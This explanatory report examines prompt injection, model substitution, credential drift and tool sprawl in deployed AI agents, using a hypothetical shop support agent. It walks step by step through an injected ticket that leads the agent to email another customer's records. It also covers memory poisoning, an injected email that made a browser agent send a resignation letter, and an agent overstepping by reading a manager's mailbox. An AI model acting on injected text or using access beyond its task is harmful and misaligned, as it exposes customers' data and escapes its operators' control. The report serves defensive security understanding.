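# Prompt injection, model substitution, credential drift and tool sprawl as runtime risks in deployed AI agents

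## Parts of a deployed agent and the four risks

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Much of what determines an agent's behaviour in use lies outside the code its developer wrote and tested: the text it reads, the model that answers its requests, the accounts it acts through, and the tools that other people's servers offer it. A runtime risk is one that depends at least partly on what the agent encounters or connects to while in use, rather than only on how its developer built it.

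The four runtime risks in this report do not form an established taxonomy. Prompt injection and model substitution have a research literature, while credential drift and tool sprawl are mostly practitioners' names for problems that any large IT department would recognise.

### One ticket, step by step

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent on its support desk to read tickets, look up customer records and send replies. The parts of this setup are ordinary.

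Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a parcel never came. The agent's program combines the shop's standing instructions, the ticket and a list of available tools into a request, and sends it to an endpoint, the network address to which an application sends requests for a model's answers. The model returns a structured call to look up the record under the customer's email address. The program runs the lookup, appends the result to the earlier text and sends it all to the endpoint again. The next answer may be a call to the parcel tracker, and the one after that a call to send a reply, at which point the loop stops. The model never accesses the customer database directly. It produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding program runs the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation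 as any such request that makes a system outside the model read, write, compute or transmit something, so a record lookup qualifies just as a refund does.

The shop can send its requests straight to the model's developer or through a relay, a third-party service that passes requests to a provider and returns the answers. The provider, the relay or the shop may also have a fallback, a rule that sends some requests to another model for safety, cost or availability.

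Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. In Microsoft's April 2026 description, the agent connects to a server and receives a list of tools, each with a name, description and parameters. The model chooses a tool based on these descriptions and fills in the arguments, and the server executes the call. Anyone can host a server. The protocol has no built-in step for checking whether a particular agent may make a particular call with those arguments at that time.

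An agent needs a credential, which is a key, token or account that grants access, to act on another system. The shop's agent has several. An API key, a long secret string, identifies the shop to the model provider. A service account, a login for a program instead of a person, gives the agent access to the customer database. An OAuth token lets it send mail from the support address without holding the support manager's password. The manager granted this token through a consent screen, and its "scopes" limit what the agent can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds session tokens and one-time passwords that arrive by email, and describes the handling of all these secrets in current agent software as ad hoc. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, points to credentials that nobody deliberately gives the agent, such as keys in the environment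 variables or mounted files of the machine it runs on. Access picked up this way is called ambient authority.

Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may take a particular action for a given person and task. The customer database can use the service account's password to verify that a call comes from the support agent, but the password doesn't show whether the requested record belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket. Security engineers call the resulting hazard the confused deputy, where a program with broad rights carries out a request on behalf of someone who lacks them.

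An agent's configuration is the model, instructions, tools, credentials and settings that it runs with at a given moment. Goel represents an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, P) of model, tool set, execution environment and privileges. In this account, the risk arises when the privileges exceed the minimum that the task requires and spread through tool calls. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a machine-readable inventory with a longer list of parts, including memory, approval rules, links to other agents and logs. The inventory is designed to let a reviewer compare two versions of an agent and see where its authority changed.

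### What a release fixes and what it leaves open

Before the shop releases version 1.0, it does internal testing, which means tests that a developer or operator runs itself, mostly before release. The release then freezes the program code and the wording of the standing instructions, but for most other parts it freezes only a reference. The code specifies which model to request, but the service at the other end of the connection determines which model answers. The code also contains the address of a tool server, which can return a different list of tools next month. It contains a token, but the token's scopes are set on a settings page in someone else's product. The tickets do not exist until customers write them.

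| Part of the support agent | Fixed at release | Can change afterwards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and standing instructions | The text itself | Nothing, short of a new release | None of the four |
| Text the agent reads | Where the text comes from | Every ticket, and every free-text field in a customer record | Prompt injection |
| Model | The name in the request | The model that answers | Model substitution |
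| Credentials | The key, token or account | What it opens, and whether the task still needs it | Credential drift |
| Tools | The addresses of the servers | The tools on offer, their descriptions, and further servers that staff connect | Tool sprawl |

Deployments differ in which parts of the agent are fixed in advance and which can change at runtime. An operator can pin some of the changeable parts, for instance by requesting a dated version of a model, while some agents load even their instructions at runtime.

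### The four risks and their names

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. This is the usual form for a support agent, because anyone who can open a ticket or fill in the delivery notes on a customer record can put text in the model's input. Surapani and colleagues make the same point with an email inbox, which the agent needs permission to read and which contains text from strangers.

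Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a model told to translate a text instead obeyed instructions inside it. Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the input itself contains a command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped that something similar might work for language models. In a note added in April 2023, however, he wrote that this separation looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the architecture of the time.

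According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in a 2023 paper. Jailbreaking, a related term, means getting a model past its own safeguards, which an injected instruction need not do. For example, a support agent may normally send customer records by email, but doing so is harmful when the request comes from an attacker.

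**Model substitution** occurs when a model other than the one named or tested answers a request, whether or not anyone discloses it. At the shop, this can happen on a busy evening when the usual model is at capacity. A rule at the relay sends some of the traffic to a smaller model, and the agent's program receives a well-formed tool call from a model that nobody at the shop has tried.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave the problem a formal statement. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives output y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the endpoint does. The provider is honest if

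P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that users send,

and a substitution has occurred if the two differ for some prompt. The stand-in may be a smaller sibling, a fine-tuned variant, a model from another family or a quantized copy, in which the provider stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Cai and colleagues name cost as one motive and load balancing as another. Their concern is the covert switch by a provider that bills for the original. For runtime risk the wider sense, which takes in disclosed fallbacks, is more useful: the shop tested one model and another is answering, and publishing the rule does not change that.

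The equation is too strict in practice. Honest providers differ in how randomly they sample, how they penalise repeated words and which default instructions they add, and each choice shifts the output, so *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, treats an endpoint as honest if any one of a set of legitimate set-ups could have produced its answers. Its honest group includes endpoints that advertise 8-bit weights, whereas Cai and colleagues list an undisclosed 8-bit copy among the substitutes. An audit's count of substituted endpoints thus depends partly on which set-ups it treats as legitimate. *API-TAIL* also defines partial substitution, in which the provider diverts only a fraction of the requests, so most answers are genuine. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the question to agents, where an endpoint may return only a tool call, with no prose for an auditor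 to examine.

**Credential drift** is the growing gap between the access an agent's credentials give and the access its present task needs or its reviewers approved. The gap can grow because the agent gains access or because its task shrinks. NHI Management Group's *Agent authority drift*, an entry in an industry glossary on machine accounts, describes a support agent much like the shop's that starts with access to customer records and a knowledge base, then gains access to billing because somebody simplified the workflow. The gap would also grow if the shop handed refunds to another team but left the refund permission on the agent's token.

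Credential drift has no standard definition, and the related terms overlap heavily. NHI Management Group's *Automation Credential Drift* covers the expansion, reuse or abandonment of credentials in automated workflows, and the group acknowledges that vendors' guidance is still evolving. Okta, which sells identity software, uses "authorization drift" for machine credentials that outlive the workflows they were issued for. Wagner (2026), in *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems*, prefers "privilege drift" or "scope sprawl", and retells a fictional case in which an audit agent starts with three permissions and gains one a month. Each addition looks reasonable, but after three months the agent can read staff pay and send email. Dutta and Moharir use "agentic authority drift" for changes in what a deployment permits its agent to do.

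*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, describes the closest match to credential drift in the research. It uses the term "permission drift and stale authorization" for cases where a token still works after the consent behind it has ended, or where permission given for one operation is used for another. The survey found almost no work on retiring tokens whose authority has lapsed.

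Two benchmarks use the term "authorization drift" for problems in how agents behave. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), it means that an agent oversteps in the middle of a task, with no attacker involved, because the extra access looks useful. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email goes through a manager's mailbox to enrich it. In *MasDrift* (2026), it means that limits set by a user get lost as several agents restate the task and pass it along. Neither benchmark measures credential drift, which is a property of the agent's access and exists even if the agent never uses a surplus permission.

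**Tool sprawl** is growth in an agent's connected tools beyond what its operator has listed, reviewed or still needs. Suppose someone at the shop connects a courier's MCP server just for its parcel-tracking tool, but the server offers a dozen tools. A translation tool from an early pilot also stays connected because nobody remembers who asked for it. The term is industry usage. It is related to Wagner's "scope sprawl" and to "connector sprawl", which in another of NHI Management Group's examples gives a security agent broader powers than its team intended. (*Always-On Agents* uses "tool drift" for an unrelated problem, in which stored biases skew which tool an agent picks.) Tool sprawl and credential drift often grow together, because a new tool tends to bring a new credential. A surplus tool that needs no credential doesn't give the agent access to another account, but it still adds a description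 written by an outsider to the text the model works from.

### How OWASP divides the same ground

Security teams are more likely to encounter these problems in lists from OWASP, an open community that ranks software security risks. In December 2025, its GenAI Security Project released the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which lists agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10).

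Prompt injection belongs mainly to ASI01, though it can also lead to tool misuse and memory poisoning. Credential drift fits ASI03, which Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. Tool sprawl fits both ASI02 and ASI04. Model substitution has no obvious place. Sotiropoulos lists models among the ASI04 components that an agent may load while running, but the concern there is malicious logic, and a relay that swaps in a cheaper model to save money doesn't fit that description well.

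The mismatch arises because OWASP mostly groups risks by what goes wrong, often with an attacker involved, while the four risks here are grouped by which part of the configuration changed. Credential drift and tool sprawl are conditions that determine how much damage an attack or an honest mistake can do, rather than attacks themselves. OWASP's separate list for MCP, which Microsoft reproduces, comes closer to covering them. It includes privilege escalation through scope creep and "shadow" servers, which are unregistered servers that appear in an agent's environment.

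OWASP also keeps an older list for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third. For that edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) weighed expert opinion against thousands of recorded incidents, and the two did not always agree. The main discrepancy was over prompt injection, which ranked first despite limited incidents, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

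### Kinds of evidence

A risk can rank first despite few recorded incidents because different kinds of evidence establish different things. Experiments show that a failure can happen and under what conditions. Experiments on attacks usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal as the test defines it. This rate does not measure how often anyone attacks. Cao and colleagues state that their benchmark does not estimate how common overstepping is in ordinary deployments. Audits compare an endpoint's answers with those of a reference model and can show that the two differ, but seldom why. Field measurements count how many deployed systems have a condition such as an unused credential or an unlisted tool, but do not show that harm followed. Incident reports show harm that did happen, but only where somebody noticed it and made it public,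 and they lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

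## How injected text and a change of model alter an agent's behaviour

The model receives the shop's whole request, from the standing instructions to the latest tool result, as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats until it has completed a reply or a tool call. The probabilities, and therefore the agent's behaviour, can change if prompt injection alters the sequence or if a different model does the calculation.

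### Instructions and data in one sequence

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces prompt injection to the way models process their input tokens. Every token passes through the same attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text, and nothing at the token level separates instructions from data. Models instead learn to follow instructions from position, formatting and statistical patterns in their training examples.

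The remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection, because it relies on a database engine running commands and storing values in separate operations. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they can only limit how often a model gets confused and how much damage follows.

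Chat models receive text inside role tags, which mark it as system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning or tool results. Training is supposed to teach the model to treat tool results as information, never as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They put identical passages of web text inside each of five tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

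They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when every tag was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as a user's message. The style of the text produced the same internal signal as the tag, and outweighed the tag when the two conflicted. A model can therefore give a tool result the authority of a user if it is written like a user's request. When Ye and colleagues reworded one kind of injected text to keep its argument but remove its style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style was a cause of its success. The gardening test used one small open-weight model, and newer models may separate roles better.

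Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether better training could ever close the gap completely. They write the input as x = s‖u, the developer's trusted text s followed by untrusted text u. A single function turns each token into a vector, so a word starts with the same vector whether the shop or a stranger wrote it. Take a position c whose vector affects a decision such as a tool call. Attention updates that vector with a weighted sum over the whole input:

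update at c = Σ α_cj v_j (trusted positions j) + Σ α_cj v_j (untrusted positions j)

Here v_j is the contribution of position j and α_cj is its weight. Training can shrink the second sum, but an agent that gave the ticket no weight could not answer it.

A later stage of the model might still sort the two kinds of text. If both are equally common, the lowest error rate that any sorting method can reach is

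P_e = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of internal vectors and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for instance, 1% of the decisions would be wrong. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect prevention.

The theorem proves less than that conclusion suggests. For the deeper layers, its proof assumes the overlap, with the success of published attacks as support. The property it shows to be unattainable is that inputs with the same meaning lead to the same decisions about tools, refusals and memory. This differs from resistance to injection, because an agent that followed every injected instruction, however phrased, would still have this property. The result is evidence against promises of a complete fix, but it gives no estimate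 of how often injections succeed.

### From a ticket to an action

A direct injection comes from someone who can write to the model, for example through a chat window on the shop's website. An attacker who uses indirect injection can't write to the model directly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* calls this the most constrained attacker position it considers, but a highly realistic one.

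A support ticket about a late parcel might include a passage asking for another customer's details in the reply. The agent's program fetches the ticket, labels it correctly and places it below the shop's standing instructions. The model should then return a call to look up the sender's record, but if the added passage influences its output enough, it returns a call to look up the other customer's record instead. The program runs the call because it has the right format and names a real tool, and the database accepts it because the service account is allowed to read any record.

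The program then appends the result to the sequence. The next request contains the other customer's address and order history, along with the injected request for them. The model returns a call to send the reply, and an ordinary email goes out from the support address. No software has crashed, and the log shows a lookup and a reply, as it does for a legitimate ticket.

The attack needs both a source and a sink. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the ticket is the source and the outgoing email is the sink. If the database released only the ticket author's record, the leak would fail even if the model followed the injected passage. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, borrows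 Willison's list of three ingredients for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A support agent needs all three to do its job.

### Entry points and stored memory

Agents with wider duties can encounter injected text through more channels. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists those channels for an agent that operates a web browser: emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. OpenAI demonstrated the problem on its own product by placing a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

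Tool results are a less obvious entry point for injected text. Delivery notes in a customer record and text from the parcel tracker look like the output of trusted software, but a stranger may have typed some of that text. Even a tool's description can contain an injected instruction.

How long an injection lasts depends on where the text is stored. While a ticket is open, the program resends the earlier text with every request, so an injected passage stays in the input. It normally disappears when the session ends. Some agents have persistent memory, a store of notes that the program loads into later sessions. If the support agent can save notes on recurring problems, an injected passage may lead it to save a false one. The program then loads that note into the input for other customers' tickets, where it looks like the agent's own experience, even after the original ticket is deleted.

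McKerchar compares such an entry to a backdoor and ranks injections by how far they spread. The lowest rank is text that affects only one session. Next are entries in an agent's own memory, followed by text that one agent passes to another in a message. The highest rank is text in a shared store that any number of agents may read.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* attributes memory poisoning to an internal adversary, who can already reach the agent's components, and considers this kind of attacker less practical. McKerchar's account suggests that the attack requires less access, since the agent itself writes the memory entry after reading an outsider's text. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported memory poisoning as one of four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

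### Why training and filters give no guarantee

A filter can block phrases known from earlier attacks, but David C points out that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them. Filters that classify the meaning of a text do better against crude attempts, but according to OpenAI, they usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. If a customer writes that a refund never arrived, a filter that receives only the message can't check whether that is true, because it has no payment record.

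Another defence is to train the model itself to ignore injected text. For Atlas, OpenAI built an automated attacker and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, examines the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. After each round, OpenAI trains the real agent to ignore the attacks that worked. OpenAI still thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference.

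Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the limit. A model may resist an injection because its internal state registers the text as a tool result, in which case rewording the injection should make no difference, or because the text resembles attacks from its training, in which case rewording can get past the defence. They think current defences rely mostly on resemblance, since models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against human testers who adapt their attacks. Pant and colleagues make a related formal argument that a finite set of training examples cannot certify a model's behaviour across the unlimited ways to encode the same content.

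Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. He warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

Lower breach rates are still useful, particularly if an attacker gets only a few attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from early 2026 for an agent that operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Later models have improved.

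Firmer limits have to come from outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards delimiters, role labels and warnings as good practice but not as a hard security boundary. The stronger options it lists include external policy engines, which are programs that decide which content may authorise an action. Pant and colleagues exclude such engines from their theorem, along with designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately. OpenAI makes a comparison with human customer service, where a company expects that someone will eventually mislead its staff and has another system cap the refunds a customer can get. For an agent, such a cap holds whatever the model outputs, but it does not stop fraudulent refunds below the limit.

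### Five routes to another model

Any resistance to injected text that training provides belongs to a particular set of weights, and a request may reach a different set. This happens most simply through an alias, a model name that the provider points at its latest version. If the shop's code requests the alias, the provider's next release changes the agent while the code stays the same. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) notes that such an update can change behaviour across all inputs without a code diff or an entry in the team's change log. Its example is the measured drift of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Rolling back the shop's code may not restore the old behaviour, because the provider controls the model.

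In a safety fallback, a classifier (a program that screens the traffic) flags an individual request as possibly dangerous, and another model answers it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a version for the company's programming interface (API) that the operator has to switch on. The operator can accept Anthropic's recommended stand-in or name up to three models, including one it has already tested. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the stand-in for about an hour. This routing is best-effort, so the original model may start answering again at any time.

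Text from outside the shop can cause the switch. Anthropic says its checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A harmless ticket about a chemistry set or a hacked account might therefore move a conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* likewise warns that the company's classifiers may occasionally reroute legitimate work.

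Quota and availability fallbacks switch an agent to another model when the requested model is overloaded or the operator has reached its rate limit. Anthropic's safety fallback does not cover these cases, so the API returns an error. A shop that wants its agent to keep working on a busy evening has to write its own fallback rule or use a relay that has one.

The operator may also install a cost router, a program that sends requests it classifies as easy to a cheaper model. At the shop, it might divert every ticket that looks like a question about parcel status. The operator chose the rule and can read it, but the router's maintainers may not be the people who tested the agent. The router can also misclassify a ticket, such as a two-line complaint that requires a difficult decision about a refund.

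Anyone can download an open-weight model and host it for others, and a host can cut its costs by serving a quantized copy. Cai and colleagues note that such a copy keeps much of the original's ability but has slightly different output probabilities, which might affect safety. The substitution is hard to detect from text alone, and the classifiers they trained to tell copies from originals did about as well as chance.

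A relay has the most freedom to substitute models because it chooses the upstream service that answers each request. *KBF* (2026) identifies the price gap between flagship and budget models as an incentive to cheat. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers both full substitution and partial substitution, which it calls mixed routing.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", relays that sell indirect access to proprietary models without documenting their upstream route. Eleven ran on open-source relay software, mostly one program and its derivative, with built-in request routing and automatic retries. These functions have ordinary uses, so their presence is not evidence of fraud.

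### Disclosure and honesty

An operator needs to know whether it can find out about a switch. Whether anyone has misrepresented the model is a separate matter.

| Route | Who sets the rule | Where a switch may be visible | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving alias | Model provider | Release notes | The provider presents a new version as the old one |
| Safety fallback | Provider, sometimes with the operator's choice of stand-in | Model name in the response or log | The response still names the original model |
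| Cost or quota router | Operator or relay | The router's logs | The operator promises its customers one model and uses another |
| Compressed copy | Host | The host's description of the model | The host advertises full precision |
| Relay | Relay | The relay's documentation, if it exists | The relay sells one model and serves another |

A provider may switch models without disclosing it and without meaning to deceive, for example when it reroutes requests under heavy load. Zhang and colleagues treat answers that differ from those of the official endpoint as evidence of inconsistency, which an unstable service can also cause. As evidence of substitution, they require a match with a specific other model, and even a match is only probabilistic. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells access under one name while its answers match another model, but add that this does not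 establish the seller's intent.

Providers also differ in how much they disclose about these changes. OpenAI shows some users a message offering a retry on a faster, less capable model, so the user decides whether to switch. In June 2026, Anthropic briefly planned to limit help with developing frontier models, with no visible sign to users. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company as saying it would do this by modifying prompts or steering the model's internal activations. There would have been no fallback to another model. Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours, after strong criticism.

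The policy was public, but nobody could have told whether it applied to a particular request. The response would also have given the correct model name. The endpoint would still have differed from the unmodified model under Cai and colleagues' equation, which compares output distributions.

### What changes for the agent

An agent's program passes the model's output to a tool, so a difference between models can become a different action, whereas a person who gets a weak answer in a chat window can ask again. The substitute model receives the same tool descriptions but may choose another tool or fill in the arguments differently, such as searching for a customer by surname instead of email address. Evidence for how much a switch affects tool choice is mostly indirect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one model's accuracy on medical questions dropped from about 84% at the official endpoint to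 about 37% through the relays, but answering questions is a different task from choosing tools.

Refusals can change even when the new model is better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. If an alias moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, an agent using it could become safer but also refuse some legitimate requests it would previously have accepted.

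Resistance to injection also varies between models. Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor here too, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to that time on an outside benchmark. When a fallback sends a request to an older or smaller model, the agent may lose some of the resistance its operator measured, even if the ticket and the tools stay the same.

Differences in format can break the program that runs the model. In Anthropic's API, a refusal by the safety classifier is returned as a successful response, with empty content if it comes before any output. A program that checks only for error codes may treat the refusal as a finished answer and mark the task complete. A replacement model that takes over partway through a task may also lack some of the earlier reasoning, because Anthropic's system drops some reasoning blocks that the new model cannot read. The operator's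 program must also omit certain tool calls made before the switch from its next request.

### The arithmetic of mixed traffic

A small share of diverted requests can have a large effect on an agent's overall failure rate. Cai and colleagues describe random mixing with the formula

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x)

where p is the probability that the advertised model answers and P_alt is the substitute's output distribution. Failure rates combine in the same way. If the tested model fails on a share a of tasks and the substitute on a share b, the total is

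F = p · a + (1 − p) · b

As an illustration, with invented figures, let the tested model fail on 2% of tasks and the substitute on 20%, and let 10% of requests go to the substitute:

F = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%

Out of 10,000 tasks, the tested model would handle 9,000 and fail on 180 of them, while the substitute would handle 1,000 and fail on 200. The agent would fail on 380 tasks in total, nearly double the 200 expected if the tested model handled them all. More than half of the failures would occur in the tenth of tasks handled by the substitute.

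The calculation treats each task as one request and assumes that the diverted requests are a random sample. The second assumption doesn't hold for a cost router, which is designed to divert easy requests. If it identifies easy tickets successfully, the substitute may fail on far fewer than 20% of them, while the tested model gets a harder mix and fails on more than 2%.

The first assumption matters more for agents. If a ticket takes five requests and each has an independent 10% chance of going to the substitute, the substitute handles at least one request in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of tickets. If we pessimistically assume that one such request raises the ticket's failure rate from 2% to 20%, the overall failure rate is 0.59 × 2% + 0.41 × 20%, or about 9.4%. If whole conversations are diverted instead, and they make up 10% of tickets, the overall rate is again 3.8%.

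The shop can estimate a by testing the named model internally, but this testing can't be used to estimate b or p, and a provider or relay may change p without telling the shop. The rise would also not be obvious in a small sample. In 100 tickets, expected failures would go from 2 to 3.8, well within the variation a support team sees between batches.

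## How an agent's credentials and tools outgrow what was approved

The damage from a misread ticket depends on what the agent can access. That access tends to grow after release, mostly through changes that seem reasonable to the people making them.

### The life of one credential

Suppose the shop's service account dates from a prototype. A developer wanted to find out whether a model could answer tickets, so she created an account that could read and write every table in the customer database. She didn't work out exactly which permissions it needed, because that would have taken an afternoon and the prototype might not have lasted the week. The prototype worked, and the shop put it into production with the same account.

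Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional incident-response exercise, starts similarly. A company that sells booking software to hotels runs a support agent called Harbor, whose credential also dates from a prototype and can read and change the data of every hotel on the platform. Company policy says such credentials expire after ninety days, but nobody added Harbor's to the schedule for replacing keys, and it still works eight months after launch.

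People tend to reuse a credential that already works. When the shop's returns team needs a nightly export, a colleague uses the support account because it already has access to the right tables. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, an article by a consultancy that maintains old business software, describes a typical find, an account created for one integration that now serves six. Each integration widened the account's access, and nobody narrowed it. OWASP's list of risks for accounts that software uses includes this kind of reuse, according to Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?*. The list also includes sharing one identity between test and production, which lets a break-in on the test system reach real customers.

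An agent's token can remain valid after the developer changes jobs. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, imagines an auditor asking about an agent that read customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on day 10 and the employee had left on day 30. The read succeeded because the token was valid for 90 days, which left it usable for 80 days after the task ended. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products for this problem, but the example doesn't depend on the company's data. In the Harbor exercise, the team goes to revoke the agent's credential and finds a second one with the same name. It had been created eleven days earlier by the account of a contractor who left in the spring. That account was outside the company's central login system, and nobody had disabled it.

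An agent can also inherit access that nobody meant to give it. If the shop builds its agent into an existing order-management application, the agent runs as that application and can use its service account, API keys and OAuth grants. A team may spend two weeks deciding that the agent will read the ticket queue and never touch production, but Convective points out that the document recording this decision shows only what the team intends. The identity the agent runs under determines what it can do. In September 2026, GitHub introduced permissions for its coding agent that let administrators block file edits or network access in sessions that GitHub runs. Convective cites these as a control that misses the problem, because they have no effect on a token that a company's own billing service has held since 2017.

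Some of the growth follows from how software requests access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises starting with a few low-risk scopes and asking for more when an operation needs them. If the server does not name a scope at the start, however, the client (the part of the agent's program that talks to the server) falls back to requesting every scope the server lists. The reason is practical: a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes it will need, so it leaves the decision to the consent screen. Later requests should combine the old scopes with the new ones:

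S_next = S_previous ∪ S_new

This keeps the client from losing permissions it already had. But a union doesn't drop any scopes, so a client that needed the refund scope once will keep requesting it.

Let G be the set of permissions a credential gives and N the set the agent's present task needs. The surplus, G \ N, is the set of permissions the agent has but doesn't need for the task, and the shortfall, N \ G, is the set it needs but lacks. In the invented history that follows, the shop's database starts with eight tables, and reading and writing each table are separate permissions.

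| Event | Account gives | Task needs | Surplus | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype goes live | 16 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| The returns team adds two tables | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Another team takes over writing ticket notes | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| A clean-up leaves only read access to orders | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody edits the account in the second and third rows. In the second row, a grant worded as "every table" covers new tables automatically, and in the third only the task changes. An alert on changes to the account's permissions would miss both events.

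Revoking surplus access is harder than granting it. The consultancy Convective says people are reasonably afraid to remove a credential from an old system because the person who knew what depended on it has left. It recommends removing unexplained credentials before an agent is deployed, while any breakage can still be traced to a deliberate change. Revoking a very broad token also disrupts every workflow that uses it, according to the Model Context Protocol guidance, so operators are often most reluctant to revoke the most dangerous tokens.

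### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A surplus permission does no harm until a request uses it, and whether that can happen by accident depends on how the program exercises its access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. On Unix, for example, a program names the file it wants and the system checks the account the program runs under, without the program ever stating which of its rights it means to use.

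The support agent's lookups work the same way. The model names a customer, and the surrounding program attaches the service account to the call, whoever the customer is. Goel describes how an agent in a restricted container may still be able to start a build pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases software. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so the agent can indirectly do things that its own credentials would not allow.

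In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account of this problem, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing data.

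Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used its own licence to write the statistics and was supposed to use the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to each write. He also asks when the code went wrong, since it was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. An agent's code can likewise become faulty without being edited, because the agent's access has changed.

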